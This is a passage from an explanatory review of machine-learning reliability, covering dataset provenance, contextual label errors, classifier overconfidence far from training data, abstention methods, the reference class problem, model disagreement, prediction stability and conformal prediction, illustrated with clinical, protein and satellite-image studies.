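The evidence against the 126 repetitions is somewhat less direct than for the other errors, because it rests mainly on the proteins' families. Published evidence contradicts the other 119 wrong predictions, about a quarter of the total. The review doesn't show how many errors came from wrong labels in the training data. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues mention other likely causes, including unequal numbers of examples for different functions and information the model didn't have. Proteins with no known function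 may also differ from the well-studied ones in the test set, which would be a distribution shift.

### Where did the records come from?

Provenance is the history of a dataset, including who collected it, how, for what purpose, and what has changed since. Without it, a developer can't tell which labels came from experiments and which from software, or whether the test cases were also in the training data. Of the 136 enzyme predictions that were correct but not new, 121 gave the same EC number as UniProt, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt that the developers used to make their training set. Someone who knew only that the predictions were correct might have counted them as discoveries.

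Provenance also matters for the descriptions of the cases. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal. The data contain no heart rates between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered its patients' actual heart rates, most would fall in this range, where the model had no training data. A developer who didn't know what the zeros meant might delete them as mistakes and lose the information that these patients probably seemed normal.

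A dataset can also be unsuitable for a purpose its designers didn't have in mind. Thomas describes the UK's Zoe app, a diet tracker that its makers quickly adapted to record COVID-19 symptoms. They designed the COVID-19 version for a short respiratory illness, so its preset options left out fatigue, brain fog and neurological symptoms. People with long COVID had to type these in every day for months. Researchers later used the data to estimate how common long COVID was, and some assumed that people who stopped using the app had recovered. Thomas doesn't say how far this assumption changed the estimates, but it would make long COVID look rarer if people stopped using the app while they were still ill.

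### When the right answer depends on the context

A model trained on accurate labels can still make contextual errors, which are answers that are right in one setting but wrong in the one where someone uses them. The setting may be a medical specialty, a place or a patient's circumstances.

Chest pain is more likely to mean heart disease in a cardiology clinic than in a family practice, because family doctors don't refer most of the patients with pulled muscles. Suppose the figures are 40% in the clinic and 5% in the practice, and the records contain six family-practice patients for every clinic patient. If the records don't show where each patient was seen, a model will give everyone with chest pain a 10% chance of heart disease. That prediction is calibrated overall, but it is a quarter of the true rate in the clinic and double the true rate in the practice. Adding a column that records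 where each patient was seen would correct the error.

The enzyme model had a similar problem because it worked from a protein's sequence alone. It assigned the protein YciO the same function as its paralog TsaC, which helps make a chemical modification found in transfer RNA. The two have similar active sites, the parts of an enzyme where the reaction takes place. But in many species the gene for YciO is beside a gene involved in processing ribosomal RNA, while the gene for TsaC usually has different neighbours. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues used this context, along with the shape and charge of the protein's surface, to argue that YciO probably has a different function, though they don't yet know what it is.

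A prediction that is right for one purpose can be dangerous for another, because context can change the question as well as the probability. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and under that care asthma does indicate a lower risk.

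### Checking the labels

The most direct remedy is to measure what one wants to know in a small random sample and compare the results with the records. In group B, where doctors had missed half the sick patients, examining 200 people would give an estimate of about 60% sick, with a margin of error of seven points, which is easily precise enough to show that the recorded 30% is wrong. The sample can be much smaller than a training set because it only has to reveal the difference between the records and the true rate.

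Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of risk scores with patients' health is the best evidence that such checks can lead to improvement. The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This shows that changing the label can remove most of the measured gap, but it doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

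The independent measurement must also capture the right quantity. What a protein can do in a test tube is only a proxy for what it does in a cell. The developers of the enzyme model tested three predictions in the laboratory, and all three proteins carried out the predicted reactions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept only one of the predictions as correct. They consider another uncertain and the third, for the protein YciO, wrong. YciO did perform TsaC's reaction in a test tube, but more than 10,000 times more slowly than TsaC does, and earlier experiments had shown that it doesn't do TsaC's job in living cells.

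In the enzyme case, tracing provenance showed that only three of the 166 correct predictions were new. To make such checks easier, Thomas recommends datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and others proposed. These documents describe how people collected a dataset, what it leaves out and which uses it suits. Thomas's main example of the value of good data is AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It relied on a public archive of protein structures begun in the 1970s and on a long-running competition with carefully designed tests. This is good evidence for well-organised data, but it doesn't show how much datasheets add.

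For the pneumonia model, an independent measurement would have meant sending asthma patients home to see how many died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers instead asked doctors about the asthma rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors worked out that intensive care was the probable cause. De Crécy-Lagard recognised the YciO error because she had studied the protein more than a decade earlier, and finding that error led her and her colleagues to check the other predictions. That was partly luck, since YciO happened to be one of the three proteins the developers had tested.

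Experts may help less if they see only individual cases and scores. At the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement made little difference. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors decided about one patient at a time, which would have made it hard to see that the algorithm was predicting costs.

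## Why is a model confident where it has no data, and can it learn to abstain?

Many common models become more confident when a patient is unlike anyone in their training data. If their confidence fell instead, a hospital would need far fewer checks.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier, which is a model that sorts cases into classes, first computes scores and then turns them into probabilities. With two classes, a single score s is enough, and the logistic function gives the probability

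p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive score gives a probability close to 1. Suppose every patient in the training data has a test result x between −1 and 1, sick patients tend to have higher results, and the trained model's score is 2x. At x = 1, the edge of the data, the model gives a 0.88 probability of illness. At x = 5 it gives 0.99995, although the training data contain no result above 1.

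The training data don't support the second figure. A function that equals 2x up to x = 1 and then drops back to zero would have the same loss on the examples, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the choice of a straight line. Extending the line may be reasonable if x is the concentration of a poison, but the model would extend it the same way if a result of 5 meant the machine was broken.

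With more than two classes, each class k gets its own score f_k, and the softmax function gives the probabilities

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_r e^(f_r)

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the developer chose. Google PAIR's online explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits. The network has to divide its probability among the ten digits whatever someone draws, so it may label a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence.

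### A theorem about ReLU networks

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that nearly all such networks make predictions with arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data.

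The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region the scores are a linear function, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row for each class. Take any input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score of class k is

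α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row for class k. The difference between two classes' scores grows in proportion to α, unless v_k · x is exactly the same for both. One class therefore pulls ahead of the rest, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's matrix has two identical rows, a condition Hein and colleagues call very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. Then for almost every x and any small ε, some multiple of x gets a confidence of at least 1 − ε. The only exceptions are directions with exact ties. The result covers the usual layers in image networks, but it doesn't directly apply to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness. A laboratory value entered in the wrong units, a thousand times too large, is closer to what the theorem describes.

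Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centred on the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl × e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every example, all the bumps shrink to zero, so the scores become equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and concluded that it should be possible to build classifiers that are unsure where they have no data. They consider it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with the same guarantee.

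They also added images of random noise to the training set and penalised the network for high confidence on them. In one version, they searched near each noise image for the input that made the network most confident, and penalised its confidence there. Confidence fell on noise and on images from unrelated datasets, while the error on the original task stayed about the same. The method requires the developer to supply examples of inputs that don't belong, and noise looks very different from the data of a patient with an unfamiliar disease.

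### Adjusting the confidence

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T. A developer chooses T after training so that the probabilities fit a held-out set of cases with known answers. With T = 2, the score 2x becomes x. The confidence at x = 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but it is still 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. The method relies on the model being as overconfident on new cases as on the held-out ones.

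An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models that start training from different random weights. Training determines what the models do near the examples but hardly constrains them elsewhere, so they tend to disagree far from the data. Suppose five digit classifiers are each 99% confident about an image of a shoe. Two classify it as a 2, and the other three as a 3, a 5 and an 8. The ensemble gives the 2 a probability of only about 40%. Averaging lowers confidence in a wrong answer only if the models disagree about it, so it doesn't help when five models have all learned to rely on the same marker on an X-ray and make the same mistake.

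Disagreement can also help to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Two models may each give an event a probability of 50%, or one may give it 0% and the other 100%. The average is the same, but only the second pair disagrees. The usual measure uses the entropy H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain answer and largest for an even split:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of the individual H's

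With logarithms to base 2, this is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) treats the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average of the individual entropies as aleatoric uncertainty.

A Gaussian process goes further and takes a weighted average over infinitely many functions. That takes too much computation for a whole network, but a developer can use one to replace the last layer, often called the head. Google PAIR explains that the confidence then depends much more directly on the distance between a new case and the training data. But the head receives only an embedding of the case, the list of numbers the earlier layers use to represent it. If those layers give a strange case an ordinary embedding, the head can't detect that the case is strange.

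A developer can also leave the model's confidence unchanged and add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues built one for models that map disasters from satellite images. They grouped the embeddings of the training images into 64 clusters. For a new image, they measure the distance to the nearest cluster's centre and divide it by the average distance for that cluster's own images, so a value of 3 means the new image is three times as far from the centre as average. They also compare the location's elevation and land cover with those in the training data, and estimate how many training images came from nearby.

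Detecting unfamiliar cases helps a model abstain only if those are the cases it gets wrong. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that this isn't always so in fetal ultrasound, where the main task was to identify which plane of the body an image shows. Networks trained to recognise the scanner were better at detecting unfamiliar images. But when the image characteristics changed, the remaining answers were generally more accurate if abstention was based on networks trained to identify the plane, contrary to the researchers' expectation. This may be because an unfamiliar scanner doesn't make every image it takes hard to classify.

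### Abstaining below a threshold

The simplest rule for abstention is that the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases.

Suppose a model would get 800 of 1,000 cases right if it answered them all. If it were less confident in every wrong answer than in every right one, abstaining on the 200 cases with the lowest confidence would remove all the errors. Abstaining on only 100 would leave 800 right answers out of 900, or 89%. In general, the highest possible selective accuracy for a model with overall accuracy a is 100% if its coverage c is no larger than a, and a/c otherwise. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, selective accuracy would stay around 80% at every coverage.

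Abstention therefore depends on how well confidence ranks the cases, which is a different property from calibration. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) measured both on small photographs in 100 categories. The calibration error in the table is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. The gap is the area between the model's selective accuracy and the best possible across all levels of coverage, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

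| | Small network: calibration error | Small network: gap | Larger network (ResNet-18): calibration error | Larger network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but hardly changed which answers it would withhold. Scaling can't change the order of answers by confidence when there are only two classes, but it can when there are more, as Rabanser and Papernot explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). For example, with T = 2, a confidence of 75% against two equally likely rivals drops to 55%, while a confidence of 73% against a single rival drops only to 62%. Such swaps usually make little difference. An ensemble can change the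 order more because it adds information about where its models disagree. But no method that uses the same records can remove the part of the gap that comes from aleatoric uncertainty.

Rabanser also gives an example in which confidence is least useful for the exceptional case. He trained a simple classifier on 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another, using a privacy method that limits how much any one example can affect the model. All the models trained with this method misclassified the lone point. Stronger privacy protection made them more confident in the wrong answer, so a confidence threshold was less likely to catch it.

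### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested most of these remedies on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, which turn images into embeddings. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. The last was a baseline that learns nothing. The researchers kept the encoders' parameters fixed and trained only a head for each of four classification datasets: ADVANCE, m-EuroSAT, RESISC45 and So2Sat. They then simulated cloud and shadow, sensor noise, and motion blur on the test images, each at five levels. Cloud covers about a fifth of the pixels at level one and all of them at level five.

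| Test images | Average accuracy, all encoders | Calibration error, satellite-trained encoders | Calibration error, photograph-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, level 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
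| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Under full cloud, the satellite-trained models were right about 15% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.56, which implies that their average confidence was roughly 70%. Solid cloud may hide too much for any model to classify the land below, but a well-calibrated model would then report low confidence.

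Results on clean images did little to predict which model would stay calibrated. Of the 16 encoders, Swin-Tiny had the highest calibration error on clean images but the lowest under cloud at level two and above. Calibration also deteriorated when Lehmann and colleagues tested the encoders with noise and blur on five datasets in which the model labels every pixel.

They tried the remedies on the four classification datasets:

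- They fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images, because a developer usually has no corrupted examples in advance. At cloud level three, the calibration error of the satellite-trained encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the others from 0.241 to 0.251.
- Ensembles of five heads lowered the error at cloud level three for 11 of the 15 trained encoders, but only by about 0.02 on average across the 15. For one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble helped at level three and made calibration worse at level five.
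- A Gaussian-process head roughly halved the error under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, it tripled the error, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The ensemble result provides little evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, because all five heads received the same embedding from the same frozen encoder and could differ only in how they used it.

Lehmann and colleagues then looked for errors that a confidence threshold would miss. They counted test images that the model misclassified with confidence above 0.9 even though the corruption had moved their embeddings by more than the median amount. These images made up 9.9% of test samples on average across the 15 trained encoders, with about 14% for satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the others. The count excludes confident errors on images whose embeddings moved less, so the total share of confident errors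 may be higher.

Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on clean data, but the gain vanished as the corruption became more severe, and turned slightly negative for the most overconfident encoders. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because withholding a tenth of the answers can raise an accuracy of 84% to at most 93%, but an accuracy of 15% to at most 17%.

The gap to the best order is therefore a better measure. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level three and 0.201 at level five. A model with accuracy a that ranked its answers at random would have a gap of −a ln a, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at these three levels. Ranking by confidence therefore removed roughly three quarters of the random gap on clean images, half at level three and less than a third at level five, as estimated from average accuracies. The order was still better than chance,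 but much too poor to make the answers left after abstaining reliable.

The embeddings of the satellite-trained encoders changed less when the images deteriorated. The researchers suggest that this made the encoders more overconfident, because the head may have received too little sign that anything was wrong. If so, a detector that uses the same embeddings would also get a weaker signal. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in size and design. The embeddings of one encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all.

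The study covers frozen encoders with simple heads, tested on simulated damage. Retraining the whole network on the task might change the result, and real cloud and sensor faults may differ from the simulated ones.

### Shifts that nobody simulated

Rabanser tested abstention under a real shift using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The gap to the best order was wider at the new hospital than at the original ones. It also widened as he artificially damaged ordinary photographs more severely.

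The evidence on calibration is more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in scanner, location, population and laboratory staining. Ensembles improved calibration on the original and the shifted data. Large pretrained networks trained further on the task were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of these pretrained networks gave the best results overall.

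These results are compatible with those of Lehmann and colleagues, who kept their encoders frozen and varied only the heads. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adjusting a single model's probabilities after training worked better when they included a few unrelated pictures, such as textures. This uses the same idea as Hein and colleagues' noise images. But in the Roschewitz study, methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. The study also measured calibration, which doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence ranks cases well for deciding when to abstain.

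Abstention lowered the failure rate in Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues' tests on mapping burn scars, floods and landslides. A map failed if its score, which accounts for both missed areas and false alarms, fell below a set threshold. Without abstention, 33% of the burn-scar maps, 21% of the flood maps and 53% of the landslide maps failed. The researchers chose which maps to withhold with a small decision tree that combined the model's uncertainty with their detectors of unfamiliar places and embeddings. This lowered the failure rate among the remaining maps on all three tasks, and did better than established single signals such as entropy.

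The tree used labelled examples of the same three tasks to learn which warning signs precede failure. A new user may not have such examples. If failures in another region have a different cause, the old signs may not predict them.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead bases abstention on likelihood ratios, which compare how typical a case is of the model's right answers and of its wrong ones. It reports better results than other methods on images and text, both when the inputs changed and when new classes appeared. This comparison doesn't show that abstention worked as well after these changes as before them.

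The same correction can also help on one dataset and do harm on another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tested eight systems that diagnose eye diseases from photographs of the retina. The researchers adjusted the systems' probabilities for how common each disease seemed to be in two outside collections, much as the hospital did for its summer patients. On one collection, the adjustment improved every system's ranking of which cases to abstain on first. On the other, it worsened the ranking in six of the eight systems when they chose only among diseases in that collection.

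### Checks from outside the model

A model computes its confidence from the same scores as its answer, so low confidence can be a useful sign that two of the classes it was trained on are nearly tied. But even when confidence is high, the case may belong to none of those classes, or the scores may mean something different at the hospital using the model. Detecting either problem requires information from outside the model.

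The simplest check compares each input with the range of the training data. It would flag the test result of 5 and the laboratory value in the wrong units, but miss an unusual combination of ordinary values and the X-ray marker whose meaning changes between hospitals.

Measuring a model's error at a new hospital requires some patients' true outcomes, and hospitals often have these only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) presents a method that corrects for both this selection and the different mix of patients at the new hospital. The researchers trained a model on intensive-care records from one hospital and estimated its error at three others. Their estimates were less biased than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method still assumes that the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes is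 the same at every hospital.

Rabanser shows that an institution could also use abstention dishonestly, by training a model to give artificially low confidence for people it wants to turn away and then presenting the refusal as caution. An outside auditor can look for this by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a separate set of cases. If the model is right about 95% of the people in a group but reports only 60% confidence, the auditor has reason to ask the institution for an explanation.

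The same comparison can detect overconfidence if the auditor includes answers the model gave as well as those it withheld. Suppose a hospital randomly picks 200 answers with a confidence above 90% and has experts check them. A calibrated model should get no more than about 20 wrong, give or take four. If the experts find 40 errors, that is good evidence that the model is overconfident for the hospital's patients, though the audit won't show which of the unchecked answers are wrong.

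## What does a prediction say about one individual?

Suppose a patient named Maria has high blood pressure and runs marathons. In her hospital's records, 12% of patients with high blood pressure had a stroke within ten years, compared with 4% of marathon runners. Only three patients belong to both groups, and none had a stroke. Her doctor would prescribe a preventive drug if her risk were 10% or more, so his decision depends on which group he compares her with.

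This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose observed frequency someone uses as the probability for one of its members, and everyone belongs to many such groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach, and cites an influential argument by Alan Hájek that the problem affects every theory of probability meant to guide what people believe. For example, treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem, because the doctor must still decide which facts about Maria his belief should depend on.

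The three patients who share both traits are too few to help. By the same calculation as for the seizures, no strokes among three people is compatible with a risk of up to 63%. The 12% and 4% don't determine the risk for people with both traits either. If high blood pressure and running are independent of each other, both among people who have strokes and among people who don't, then

odds for both traits = odds for the first × odds for the second ÷ odds for all patients

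This gives Maria a risk of 9.7% if the stroke rate among all patients is 5%, and 4.9% if it is 10%. But three patients can't show whether the independence assumption is true.

### Choosing a group

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are suitable statistics. This works well when one class lies inside another. If the hospital had good figures for women with high blood pressure, the doctor could use those instead of the figures for everyone with high blood pressure. The advice doesn't help with Maria, because neither of her two large groups contains the other.

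Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) discuss a similar case in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers, but there are no figures for people in both groups. One well-known system for choosing reference classes then gives only a range of 0 to 1 for Fred's probability of heart disease, which is no help. Bacchus and colleagues object that Fred still has to decide what to do, and they think the two figures should be combined in some way.

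They also show that the narrowest class can be absurd. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class made up of himself and all the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis, where the hepatitis rate is close to zero. A ban on classes defined by "either this or that" would exclude this one, but it would also exclude useful ones. For example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs in 2% of babies from either of two populations, and someone may know only that combined figure.

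Another response is that Maria has no single true probability for the doctor to find. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God chose half the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Nobody could use weather records to tell which world they were in.

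Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which includes a choice of what to take into account. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped women differently could have given her another number.

Some predictions are still better than others. Höltgen judges a method by whether it is calibrated on the sets of cases that matter for the decision, such as 500 patients who all have a predicted stroke risk of 9% and whom the drug would help or harm to the same degree. He proves that if the predictions for each policy, such as treating all of them or none, are calibrated in this way, the policy with the higher expected benefit will also have the higher actual total benefit.

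That justifies a policy for 500 people, but Maria may still object that the 500 include runners whose risk is much lower. Hu's argument supports her. A model can be calibrated among patients with high blood pressure and among runners without being calibrated among runners with high blood pressure. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor we can put the people it gets wrong in their own group. Calibration doesn't determine which groups should count, so someone has to choose them.

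### When two good models disagree

Different models can give Maria different risks, just as different reference classes do. Two models may be equally accurate overall and still put her risk at 12% and 4%. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) cites a 2005 comparison in which equally valid models gave divergent predictions of death for heart attack patients.

Roth and colleagues show that two people who accept the same data can resolve such a disagreement. Suppose models A and B differ by more than 10 percentage points for 2,000 of 10,000 patients. For 1,200 of these patients, A predicts the higher risk of stroke, averaging 30% against B's 10%. The averages can't both be right, and 1,200 patients are enough to check them. If 26% of these patients had a stroke, B was 16 points too low on average and A was 4 points too high. The researchers' procedure then adds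 16 points to B's prediction for each of the 1,200 patients.

This correction always makes B more accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, falls by the group's share of all patients times the square of the correction, here 0.12 × 0.16², or about 0.003. The two sides then compare A with the corrected B and repeat the process.

To see why it must end, suppose the models differ by more than ε for a share α of people. In at least half of these cases the same model gives the higher number, so there is a group with a share of at least α/2 in which the average predictions differ by at least ε. The observed rate in that group must be at least ε/2 away from one of the averages. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least

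(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. The process stops when the models' predictions differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people.

The data for these checks must be new to both models. The amount required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how many details describe each person, which is why Roth and colleagues call it remarkably small. But it grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), so guaranteeing close agreement takes a lot of data. This expression is about three million for agreement within five points on 95% of people, and ten billion for agreement within one point on 99%. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the models may agree with much less data, but a single hospital would have too little data to rely on the guarantee.

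The corrected model may also be a different kind of model from the original. If B was a short formula that a doctor could work out by hand, the corrected version is that formula plus a list of exceptions, each defined by an earlier disagreement with A. A hospital that insists on a simple formula may have to accept that another, equally accurate one would give different predictions for some of its patients.

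Agreement between the models doesn't prove that they are right. Two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of rain every day agree completely, but both would have to revise their forecasts if a third could predict the wet days. The models may also share a flaw in the data. If both predict the cost of care and the hospital checks them against cost, their predictions can come to agree even if they are wrong about how ill a patient is.

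Agreement between two models on 99% of people does not help the other 1%, who receive conflicting predictions. Roth and colleagues call one of these people Kasey, and suggest that a panel of experts could look at his case or that he could receive the more favourable of the two predictions. They argue that this is practical because few people are like him. That depends on the data being representative. If the records contain too few people like Kasey, his group may make up much more than 1% of the population.

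### Would another sample have given the same answer?

Even a single developer could have got a different prediction for Maria if other patients had happened to come to the hospital. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examine what they call a model's stability, which is how much the model and its predictions would change if the developer had used another sample of the same size from the same population.

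A developer can use bootstrapping to estimate how much Maria's figure depends on which patients were in the sample. She draws patients at random from her own records, putting each one back after drawing, until she has a dataset of the original size. Some patients appear in it several times and others not at all. She then trains the model again on this dataset and records its prediction for Maria. She repeats the process 1,000 times and uses the spread of the predictions as her estimate.

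A person's predicted risk can vary widely depending on which sample was used to build the model. Riley and Collins simulated a population in which only one of 11 recorded features affected the outcome. They built models from samples of 50 to 5,000 people and compared the predictions for nine individuals whose true risks ranged from 10% to 90%. With the smaller samples, the predictions for one person often ranged from 0% to 100%. They became much more stable as the samples grew.

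Average performance can hide this instability. If a person's true risk is p and the model predicts f, the expected Brier score for that person is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For a patient whose true risk is 20%, predicting 20% gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, and predicting either 10% or 30% gives 0.17. Two refitted models could therefore differ by 20 percentage points for every such patient and have the same expected score, only 0.01 worse than the best possible.

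Some tools already report the uncertainty. CRASH estimates how likely a patient with a head injury is to die or be severely disabled within six months. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a risk of 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The risk is high across that whole range, so the uncertainty may make little difference to his care. It would matter more if the interval ran from 8% to 89%, because his risk could then be either low or high.

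Near a threshold, even a little uncertainty can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were 5% or more. The fitted model gives him a risk of 5.1%. The average of his bootstrapped predictions is lower, at 4.7%, because their distribution is lopsided. The researchers consider that average the better estimate, which suggests he shouldn't have the biopsy. But the two figures differ by less than half a percentage point, so he might reasonably conclude that the model isn't precise enough to decide by and ask for another test.

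A developer can also give each person the average of the refitted models' predictions, a method known as bagging. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) notes that this makes predictions more stable, but argues that doctors need explanations they can follow, which are harder to get from hundreds of models than from one.

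Stable predictions can still be wrong. Bootstrapping reuses the same records, so it can't reveal a biased selection of patients or a faulty label. Every refitted model also keeps the developer's assumptions. If the developer assumed that blood pressure and running affect stroke risk independently, Maria's 1,000 predictions may lie close together even if that assumption is false for people with both traits.

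### Sets of answers with a guarantee

The interval from CRASH describes uncertainty about a risk, whereas conformal prediction addresses uncertainty about the outcome itself. It gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the actual one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives probabilities for several diagnoses, and 99 patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used to train it. The hospital scores each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. It then sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.8. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 20%. If the model gives pneumonia 60%, heart failure 25% and everything else less than 20%, the list contains pneumonia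 and heart failure.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order. The set contains her diagnosis if that score is among the lowest 95, so the chance that it does is 95%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model usually produces larger sets.

But the guarantee holds only on average over patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for everyone in a group that makes up 90% of patients, but for only half of the other patients, overall coverage is still 95%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model has memorised the answers for 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its sets can reach 90% coverage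 by always containing the right answer for the people it has seen, even if they never do for anyone else.

Maria would want 95% coverage for people exactly like her. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee this for every individual without assumptions about the population. If the descriptions include a continuous measurement, such as an exact blood level, the records will almost certainly contain nobody with exactly her description. The records would therefore look the same whatever outcomes people matching it had. A method guaranteed to be right about those people whatever the truth is must allow for every outcome, which makes its prediction sets useless. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) credits this result to Vovk and others in 2005.

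Even a weaker promise, such as 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, usually means much longer lists for everyone. All the errors might fall in one such group, so a simple way to be safe is to raise the overall coverage to 99.5%.

A more practical compromise is to choose the groups in advance and calculate a separate threshold for each. Each group then has its own guarantee, but for 95% coverage it needs at least 19 patients with known diagnoses. With fewer, the method has to include every possible answer. Only three patients share Maria's traits, which is too few. She can have one guarantee as a patient with high blood pressure and another as a runner, but neither applies specifically to runners with high blood pressure.

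### Coverage after the population has changed

Zhou and colleagues use the data to determine the groups. Their method is for an organisation that already has a model, wants to use it on a changed population, and can get correct answers for a few hundred or a few thousand new cases. The organisation uses half of these cases to train a second model, called the audit model, to predict whether the old model's answer will be right, and the other half to calculate the conformal thresholds.

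One version uses the audit model to adjust the old model's probabilities and guarantees only overall coverage. Another groups new cases into bands by how reliable the audit model predicts the old model will be, and guarantees coverage in each band. Cases where the old model is likely to fail then tend to get longer lists, while the others can keep short ones.

The researchers tested this on the Camelyon17 tissue images, training the old model at one hospital and then using a population in which 10% of the images came from another. All the methods reached the 90% target overall. On the images where the old model was unreliable, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of 90%, while the new method came closer without making its prediction sets much larger on average. Retraining the old model on the new cases produced unnecessarily large sets. Tests on artificial data and damaged photographs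 gave similar results.

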